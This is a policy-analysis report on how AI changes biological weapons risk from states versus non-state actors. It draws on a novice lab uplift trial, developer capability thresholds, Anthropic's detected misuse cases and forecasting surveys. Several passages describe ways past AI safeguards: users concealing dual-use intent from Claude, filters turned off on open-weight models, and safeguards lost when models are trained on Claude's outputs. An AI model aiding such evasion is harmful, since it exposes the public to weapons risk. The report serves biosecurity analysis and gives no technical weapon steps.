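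Insiders account for a larger share of the risk as safety improves, because filters and protective suits don't stop someone who wants the disease to escape. If there were one accidental infection for every 1,000 years of work and only 5% of those infections spread widely, the same insiders would cause more than a third of the pandemics.

### How AI could change the chance of such a programme

There is little direct evidence about whether AI will make governments more likely to start biological weapons programmes, so any answer is mostly inference. The closest precedent is the Soviet expansion of the early 1970s, which Zilinskas attributes to newly discovered biotechnology. AI could have a similar effect if it seemed to remove the technical limits that Soviet scientists could not overcome. A government that suspected a rival of using AI to develop biological weapons might also start its own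 programme.

Zilinskas thought in 2016 that Russia might revive its biological weapons programme, because Vladimir Putin had promised new weapons based on technologies including "genetics", and the military's biological institutes remained closed to outsiders. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove that a new programme exists. AI may have little effect if governments agree with the professionals Olvera interviewed that biological weapons are bad weapons, since making them easier to produce would not make them more useful.

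AI could also reduce the number of people a programme needs. If ten people could do the work of 100, and each faced the same danger as before, the programme would have a tenth as many accidental infections. But it would also be cheaper and harder for foreign intelligence agencies to find, so more governments might start one. Ten such programmes would together have as many accidental infections as one large programme.

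## Whether AI helps weak attackers more than state programmes

AI can add to the danger of biological weapons by letting more people do what experts already do, and by letting experts do what nobody could do before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 50 specialists in June 2025, calls these effects "diffusion" and "amplification". Participants mainly associated diffusion with chatbots, which can explain a procedure or help someone work out why it failed. They associated amplification with biological design tools, specialised AI models that help scientists choose designs and experiments.

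If AI gives more people the ability to attack, that supports the view that non-state actors account for most of the risk, because almost all of those people work outside weapons programmes. If AI makes existing experts more capable, that supports the view that states do, provided that governments employ most of the experts who might build a weapon. This second effect matters more as the threshold for a catastrophe rises. Suppose design tools let a state programme replace a weapon that would kill 10 million people with one that would kill 100 million. The expected deaths from the programme would rise tenfold with no change in the chance of an attack, and it could kill more than 1% of humanity for the first time.

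AI's help to state programmes can also end up helping weaker attackers. A design that only a national laboratory can produce today could become available to less skilled people once somebody publishes it or a chatbot can reproduce it.

Some participants doubted that anyone could predict how quickly AI would change what attackers can do, because so much in biology depends on practical skill and on experiments that don't always give the same result when repeated. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and based on tests of models created in 2022.

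### What novices gained in the laboratory

The largest test of diffusion so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers.

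Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus. They used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

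The trial does make a very large benefit unlikely for these people over these eight weeks. A rough calculation from the raw counts puts the effect of AI somewhere between ten percentage points fewer completions and seven points more. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, starts his scenario of more capable AI at a rise of ten points, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. (The comparison is loose, because his scenario concerns science graduates.)

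AI users did better on some measures short of completion. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them kept a culture of cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by more AI users than non-users. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, and they chose this analysis after the planned comparison had shown no clear difference, so it deserves less weight.

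The same statistical model estimated a gain of only about 1.3 for the whole core sequence. Multiplying the 1.4 gain across the steps of an attack would be a mistake because the steps aren't independent.

SecureBio and RAND later examined the models' incorrect advice, which was often about what materials to use. Heavy AI users did no better than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do a delicate procedure may teach more than reading instructions for it.

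The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Its participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attacker could also spend a year on the work and get far more practice with AI than the trial's four-hour lesson provided. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy supplies, avoid the police or combine the separate tasks into one project.

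Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* mentions another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, but its participants worked on computers, so their results didn't depend on manual skill.

### Better plans and better-trained users

AI has improved written plans much more than laboratory results. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every participant made at least one critical error. Opus 4 was also among the models that novices used in the laboratory trial, where AI made no clear difference to completion. The two trials had different participants and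 tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a 2.5-fold improvement in planning can bring very little improvement in laboratory work.

People with more training may gain more. Anthropic's evidence for this comes from tests of Claude Mythos 5, a model it released to a restricted group of users in June 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using AI to plan the defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

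Six teams are too few to show that AI made specialist knowledge irrelevant. Even if it had, non-specialists would take the top two places, as they did here, only one time in five. That result would be less likely if specialists kept a modest advantage, but still possible. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours. No team worked without AI for comparison, but the expert graders guessed that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

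In the chemical tests, Mythos 5 was more useful the more the user already knew. Users whom Anthropic calls non-experts also did better with the model than with the internet alone, but only ten people took part, and these non-experts were chemists with doctorates, who are very different from the disturbed loner Amodei describes.

Expertise matters partly because experts can recognise the model's mistakes, as in GTG-1002's espionage campaign. Mythos 5 produced overoptimistic plans, got arithmetic wrong and sometimes invented data. Greater accuracy would therefore help novices most, while improvement in original thinking, at which Mythos 5 was weak, would do more for experts who have already reached the limits of published knowledge.

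For now, the largest gains may go to people between these extremes, trained scientists who lack a rare specialty. These could be a few biologists in an organised group or the staff of a small state programme like Iraq's, so this doesn't clearly make either states or non-state groups the larger risk. A programme on the Soviet scale would already have the specialists and would mostly gain speed, though no published trial measures how much.

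### Which attackers the thresholds describe

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tighten their safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

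The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar division between "High" and "Critical" capability. In the table, "left out" means that the threshold doesn't measure the help such attackers get, though the safeguards that follow may still block them.

| Threshold | Attackers described | Help that counts | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Significant help with a known weapon | Experts and state programmes |
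| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams without a world-leading specialist | Replacing the specialist in work on a novel weapon | Novices, and states that already employ such specialists |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with a known weapon | Experts and state programmes |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts | Making a highly dangerous novel weapon possible | Experts who want a known weapon |

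Neither framework has a level for an expert team that wants to make a known weapon more quickly. The Soviet smallpox programme would have been such a team.

In 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, and the change affects how the threshold applies to state programmes. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, gives the earlier wording, under which a model qualified if it could "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to cause far more damage than COVID-19. Under version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the model must be able to replace a specialist. Anthropic regards this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

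A model can give a lot of help to a team that already has specialists without reaching Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Although that sounds close to significant help, Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2 because it couldn't replace most world-class specialists. It called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and restricted advanced biology in the public version anyway.

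In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

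In February, Anthropic believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its best models, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed thieves from this assessment. In June, it acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, though it didn't think any state was making this a priority.

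Anthropic also supplies Claude on isolated networks, without the biological filters, to US government users with security clearances. This is useful for biodefence, and the users go through substantial vetting. But the filters then don't protect against a cleared insider of the kind the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, or against the US government itself.

OpenAI likewise gives approved institutions more access than the public. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, which uses the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions about biology. It refused 9% of the questions on a test of knowledge related to biological risks, compared with 29% for Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI rates it as High rather than Critical in biology and still trains it to refuse requests for weapons.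 Only organisations OpenAI has approved can use it, and government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

Such checks should keep out lone actors and most terrorist groups. They are less reliable against a weapons programme hidden inside a respectable institute, as Biopreparat was. As the checks get better, states and insiders will account for a larger share of the remaining misuse.

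### What Anthropic has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes the five biology cases that the press reported in September, and is more specific than most of the coverage about the scientists' connections to governments.

In one case, virologists asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The application looked civilian, but the work would be done at a military research institute. Claude's filters blocked the requests. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

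The filters did not stop the other work. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory's poxvirus project, which aimed partly to weaken the virus. Anthropic had assessed Opus 5 in July as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The remaining two researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, with support from national programmes. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

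Four of the five cases involved a state grant, laboratory or research programme. That is evidence that scientists with government support want American AI for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, and will hide who they are to get it. But Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and doesn't take the cases to mean that Claude is about to cause a biological attack.

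Some of the coverage went further than Anthropic's own claims. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* added "Iran-linked cases" to its headline, although Anthropic withheld the names of the countries in all the biology cases.

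The group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, not biological weapons, and used Claude in place of software engineers. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the New York Times infers from the context that the group is the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. If this is right, the group counts as non-state unless Iran directed the work.

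In the Yemeni case, AI provided skilled labour to an organisation that already had hardware and some expertise. This help had limits, because the group still needed a rocket that flew. Hacking has no comparable physical step, and Anthropic finds that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hacking operations and individuals.

None of the five biology cases involved a novice or a terrorist, but the cases can't be used to estimate how often each class of attacker tries. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A beginner whose first question was blocked by a filter would be unlikely to be included. The company also searched for activity associated with the institutions of hostile states. One search covering 30 days found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

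Anthropic's rules also skew the sample. A scientist in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude breaks the rules just by using it, while an American could plan the same experiment and attract less suspicion. The most skilled attackers are also the best at making their work look innocent, so the sample may miss them.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. The developer can't ban the user or see the conversation, and the user can turn off any filters around the model. This removes most of the protections described above, but the effect depends on who is using the model.

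Open models remove the most obstacles for lone actors, who have few other ways round a refusal. The 2025 laboratory trial is a fair guide to what lone actors would have gained at the time, because its models also ran without filters. Today's open models are probably better than those in the trial. If they lag behind closed models in biology by about as much as AISI found in cyber tests, they overtook most of the trial's models by about the spring of 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, needed stronger protections.

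An organised group can afford the computers to run a large model itself, so police can't get records of its questions from an AI company. If a few of its members are trained, it could also use open biological design tools, which can be powerful despite being much smaller than a general chatbot. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to the Hindustan Times. But users of such tools must understand the results and have a laboratory to test them, so the tools help groups that already have scientists more than they help lone actors.

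State programmes gain less ability, because a large state could train its own model or steal one. They still benefit from the secrecy. One user whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research was already running a private model on an internal network while using Claude to build software for attacking air defences.

Abilities may also spread from closed models to open ones. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies, several of which publish open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of covertly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's research found that a model trained this way can pick up dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them, but the finding about safeguards is still plausible.

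A good open model makes safeguards on all other models less useful. Suppose filters on closed models would prevent 90% of the harm that AI adds through non-state attackers. If half of the people they block switch to an open model that is 80% as helpful, the filters prevent only 54% of that harm. The filters do little to stop state programmes, so open models leave the risk from states nearly unchanged and raise the share that comes from non-state attackers.

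## Where forecasters and biosecurity experts disagree

Nobody can yet measure how much AI has changed the risk from each kind of attacker, so some researchers have asked people to forecast it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a track record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. They made separate forecasts for biological attacks by states and by non-state actors.

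Participants first made forecasts alone, and then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides tried to persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but warns that they aren't necessarily correct. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few participants can have had today's AI systems in mind.

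### Who would carry out the attacks

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the median number of biological attacks that each group expected by 2050.

| Type of attack | Biosecurity experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state, at least 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 |
| State, at least 1,000 deaths | 1.4 | 1 |
| Non-state, at least 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 |
| State, at least 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 |

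The forecasts can be fractions because the cause of an outbreak may remain uncertain. In a similar question about laboratory accidents, an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an escape.

Superforecasters expected states and non-state actors to carry out the same number of attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, but they expected states to carry out about four-fifths of those that kill at least 100,000. Their median forecasts imply that about one in seven of the state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least 100,000, compared with one in 26 of the non-state attacks. Biosecurity experts expected non-state actors to carry out 59% of the attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, and their median forecasts for attacks that kill at least 100,000 were zero for both states and non-state actors.

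Biosecurity experts and superforecasters disagree less about who is dangerous than it first seems. The experts leaned towards non-state actors only at the threshold of 1,000 deaths, and the superforecasters leaned towards states only at 100,000. These views are compatible because attackers with more resources tend to account for more of the risk at higher thresholds.

An older survey, *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), questioned 59 American specialists in two anonymous rounds, with feedback in between. They also thought non-state actors significantly more likely than states to use a biological weapon in the following ten years, and open use by a state especially unlikely. They rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, but not by a significant margin over other non-state actors. These judgements don't cover how many people an attack would kill.

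The tournament's experts gave a median forecast of 10.5 countries thought to have biological weapons programmes by 2050, compared with 7 for the superforecasters. Yet the experts' median for large state attacks was lower than the superforecasters'. The experts may have thought that governments would build such weapons but almost never use them on a large scale, though there are other explanations for the zeros.

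### How to count past attacks

Participants disagreed about which past events to count. Most of the tournament's teams counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the threshold. No non-state attack has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, while Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War killed at least thousands. Some teams also counted the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples and the siege of Caffa in 1346, where a Mongol army may have tried to spread plague. A forecaster who uses this record starts with a higher rate for states than for terrorists.

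If the historical record includes failed attempts, or cases in which a group would have used a weapon had it been able to get one, Aum Shinrikyo becomes a precedent for non-state attacks. Williams reports that forecasters disagreed about whether to include such cases. This disagreement is much the same as the one over whether terrorists have lacked the ability or the desire to use these weapons. If AI removes the difficulty, past failures become a better guide than past successes to how often people would try.

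The number of past attacks by states is also uncertain. The tournament's organisers counted no biological attack as having killed 100,000 people, but some estimates put the deaths from Japan's attacks above that. If those estimates are right, one such event in a century would imply about 0.28 more by 2050, nearly twice the superforecasters' forecast of 0.15. If they are too high, the forecast depends almost entirely on judgement about how technology and governments will change.

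### Whether anyone would want to use the weapons

Many of the tournament's participants thought that biological weapons had little strategic value for states or non-state groups, because they are costly to develop and hard to aim. One asked why a state would choose them for mass killing when it has bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative thought the deliberate use of a disease that could cause a pandemic was the least likely scenario, because the attacker could not control the harm. The forecaster also cited 9/11 as proof that terrorists can get the world's attention by simpler means.

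Other participants in the tournament identified attackers to whom these objections don't apply. A government without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, and people who want to kill everyone would see its indiscriminate effects as an advantage. Some also thought technology might eventually make the weapons cheaper or easier to aim.

Forecasters who agree that technology will make biological weapons more attractive can still disagree about who will use them, because the weapons could become more attractive in different ways. If they became cheaper, that would mostly help people who already want mass death. If they could spare their owner's population, states would lose one of their main reasons not to use them.

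### Why the experts' forecasts seem inconsistent

The experts' forecasts for large attacks are hard to reconcile with their forecasts for the worst catastrophes. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that a genetically engineered disease would cause each outcome by 2100.

| Outcome | Biosecurity experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
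| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

The biosecurity experts gave extinction from disease 100 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they expected fewer attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. A disease that caused extinction would kill tens of thousands of times that many.

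The different end dates could explain part of the gap, since the attack questions ended in 2050 and these questions ended in 2100. If the experts' 10.25% were spread evenly over the period, about 3.7 percentage points would fall before 2050. The dates could explain the whole gap only if the experts expected nearly all the danger to come after 2050.

A median of zero can also obscure higher estimates from some experts. If five experts expected 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 large attacks, their median would be zero but their average would be 0.3. Some people may have answered with the most likely number of attacks, in which case anyone who thought a large attack had a 30% chance could reasonably have put zero. The zero medians are therefore weak evidence that the experts thought large attacks nearly impossible, and no evidence that they thought states and non-state actors equally dangerous.

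Different experts may also have answered different questions. The attack questions were optional, and the organisers asked about extinction and the death of 10% of humanity in surveys at the beginning and end. They kept these questions out of the main tournament because written discussion of them might have produced dangerous information. Fourteen biosecurity experts completed the first survey, but only seven completed the last. The 1% for extinction is the median of those seven answers.

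The attack questions also didn't cover some routes to catastrophe. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of an AI system that releases a disease by itself, which they might not have counted as a non-state attack. Accidents are another such route, but they don't explain why the experts were more worried overall, because the experts expected slightly fewer laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did (0.5 compared with 0.68).

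Williams also raises the possibility that one or both groups never checked their overall estimates against their estimates for particular causes. The published medians don't rule this out.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how bad the worst case could be. Their median forecasts imply that the experts expected about a third of the catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected only one in 80. The two groups gave similar odds that a natural disease would kill that many people (0.85% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters), but the experts were more worried about what people might do with engineered diseases. They may have believed that a person or group trying to kill everyone would design a disease to leave no survivors, but the organisers didn't ask who would cause the extinction.

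### Who counted as an expert

The tournament's biosecurity experts were an unusual sample of the profession. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the organisers recruited some participants through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of experts across all fields, and 9% of superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many effective altruists regard existential risk as a priority. Williams expects these biosecurity experts to be more worried about extreme catastrophes than people at an ordinary health security conference.

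Olvera argues that advocacy and policy organisations have incentives to concentrate on worst-case scenarios, which makes AI-enabled biological weapons seem closer and easier to get in public debate than they do to people who work in the field. A survey that recruits experts through such organisations may therefore overstate how worried the whole profession is.

This kind of selection probably affects estimates of the total risk more than the ranking of states and non-state actors. But it could affect the ranking too, because people who worry about extinction have a particular reason to think about attackers who want to kill everyone.

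### Forecasts that assume more capable AI

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), dealt directly with AI. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had doctorates, and 22 superforecasters to forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The median expert gave a 0.3% chance. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the summary, which does not give their exact figures.

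The superforecasters of 2022 were more pessimistic than the experts. Their medians for large attacks by states and non-state actors add up to 18.8% by 2050, an average of about 0.67% a year, which is more than twice the 0.3% that experts gave for 2028. The comparison is rough because the 2022 participants may have expected most of the danger to come in later decades.

The experts' new forecasts were much lower when the institute asked them to assume that companies kept their best models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

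The published summary doesn't divide the risk between states and non-state actors, but the effect of the safeguards gives a clue. They prevent 68% of the expected epidemics in that scenario. By the earlier formula for the remaining risk (1 − ec), the attackers that safeguards can affect must account for 68% of the risk if the safeguards stop all of them, and more if they don't. Most of those attackers are presumably non-state, because a large state programme can train its own models and make its own DNA.

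This inference applies only if AI has already helped a huge number of non-experts, as the question told the experts to assume. The experts could have believed that, without such help, states account for most of the risk. The inference also treats group medians as though they were one person's consistent beliefs.

As an illustration, if the superforecasters' four-to-one ratio from 2022 applied to the 0.3% baseline, states would contribute 0.24 percentage points and non-state actors 0.06. If AI then raised the total to 1.25% and all of the increase came from non-state actors, the states' share would fall from 80% to 19%. The superforecasters could therefore be right that states accounted for most of the risk before modern chatbots, even if non-state actors would account for most of it once AI became much more helpful.

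### How hard people expect laboratory work to be

Some of the disagreement over AI comes from different beliefs about how much tacit knowledge matters. The laboratory trial in which AI made no clear difference to novices' success was a chance to test those beliefs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The table shows their median predictions for how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

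| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the least accurate even about people without AI, whose success they overestimated more than fourfold. They also thought the work was easier for beginners than the superforecasters did, although people who stress tacit knowledge usually appeal to the experience of laboratory workers. One possible reason is that people who mastered a technique long ago forget how often they failed while learning it.

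The differences between the groups could be due to chance. The virologists' higher forecast for AI users fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), and the superforecasters' lower forecast fell well short (p = 0.239). However, the order of the three groups held in more than three-quarters of the random samples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

The same people forecast the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. This outcome includes accidents as well as attacks, so the forecasts don't directly show which attackers matter most. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median was 0.18% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, a group that included ten superforecasters and no virologists. Accuracy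 in predicting how novices would do in a laboratory therefore had little bearing on how worried people were.

Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small, given that the median forecast had been that 27% of AI users would succeed and only 5.2% did. Perhaps many participants thought that novices were only a small part of the danger, or that the performance of mid-2025 AI models was a poor guide to that of 2028 models.

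The participants also estimated outbreak risk under different possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of AI users succeeded, compared with 5% of those without AI, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the AI users succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the 2025 study's influenza scenario. If only 5% of AI users succeeded, that would leave it at 0.3%.

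A fivefold increase in novices' success thus raised the expected risk to only 2.3 times its original level. This would happen if about a third of the risk came from people whose chances of success rise in proportion to those of novices, and the rest of the risk stayed the same. The tenfold increase implies a similar share, 37%.

The result suggests that the typical participant didn't think novices accounted for most of the risk at the level of success seen in the trial. If participants also expected a model that helps novices so much to be useful to experts, the novices' own share would be smaller than a third. The third can't be taken as the share of risk from all non-state actors, because the other two-thirds could include terrorist groups with trained members, as well as state programmes and accidents in ordinary laboratories.

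Participants expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of AI users would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that on other tests, AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected.

### When a test score and the danger come apart

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert's estimate for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%.

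But the later survey of 77 people, taken after o3 had passed the test, still found a median of 0.3%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later survey had different participants and a slightly wider definition of a disaster, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. However, the wider definition should have raised the estimate.

One explanation is that the experts, when asked to picture an AI that beats expert virologists, may have imagined one that was also better at everything else that matters to an attack. A model passed the written test, but novices using that same model failed in the laboratory. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on the test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work.

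This is a reason for caution about the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%, because its size depends on whether success on a test reflects a real ability to cause harm. AI may still add to the risk, since a trained scientist may be able to use advice that a beginner can't.

### Thorstad's criticism of high estimates

Some of the highest estimates of biological risk come from individual scholars rather than surveys. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over about a century. That is more than three times the tournament experts' estimate for extinction and about 300 times the superforecasters' estimate. Ord's outcome is broader, however, because it includes a permanent collapse of civilisation.

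Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for his estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that someone makes a disease capable of ending civilisation. Both sides accept that laboratories have had accidents, that biotechnology is advancing quickly and that the Soviet Union had a huge weapons programme. But these facts don't show how anyone would make such a disease, or why the chance would be 1 in 30.

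Thorstad's objections concern both states and non-state groups. Ord writes that the logic of deterrence might push superpowers or rogue states to build a weapon that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad replies that Ord's single sentence isn't enough to establish this, especially since governments already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim much better. He also quotes a specialist who thinks that 20 years of work in the Soviet bioweapons programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

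Ord's main example of a non-state threat is the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that even if it did, its motive would not be evidence that new technology will give such a group the means. Ord asks what will happen when the people able to cause a pandemic include a group like Aum, but Thorstad objects that this is a question rather than an argument.

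One reader replied that Thorstad relies too much on present technology. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. The Soviet example is limited in the same way, because Soviet scientists worked with the methods of the 1980s. Another reader accepted that later technology could be more dangerous but still found Ord's number arbitrary, and pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too.

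The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks past failures prove that the danger will stay small. It doesn't justify the figure of 1 in 30, since uncertainty about the technology of 2085 is equally compatible with 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate depends mainly on personal judgement, but his criticism gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.01% either.

Accepting all of it would also not settle whether states or non-state groups account for most of the risk, since even a very small total risk can come mostly from one of them.

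### Whether a good record helps

Superforecasters' forecasts of attacks would deserve more trust if their accuracy carried over to rare and distant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters did almost exactly as well as experts forecasting in their own field, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

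One reason the rule did well is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts of biological attacks are hard to test for the same reason. If one person gives a large attack a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%, ten years without an attack would surprise neither, because even at 1% a year the chance of such a decade is about 90%.

Superforecasters were also more surprised than experts by the progress of AI. They had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given 8.6%. One reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to be careful with superforecasters' low estimates of dangers that depend on what AI can do, although their scepticism was better justified on the novice trial.

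The institute found no significant relationship between how accurately people predicted these short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction.

Discussion during the tournament didn't bring superforecasters' and experts' estimates closer. By the end, superforecasters had cut their median estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered diseases by about a factor of ten, while the experts' median had risen slightly. In the survey about the novice trial, by contrast, opinions about outbreaks converged considerably after participants saw the result and each other's forecasts. Further experiments may therefore reduce the disagreement about novices, but they would do much less to settle whether a government would use a contagious weapon. Neither the 2025 study nor the later survey published a new forecast that separates governments from other attackers.
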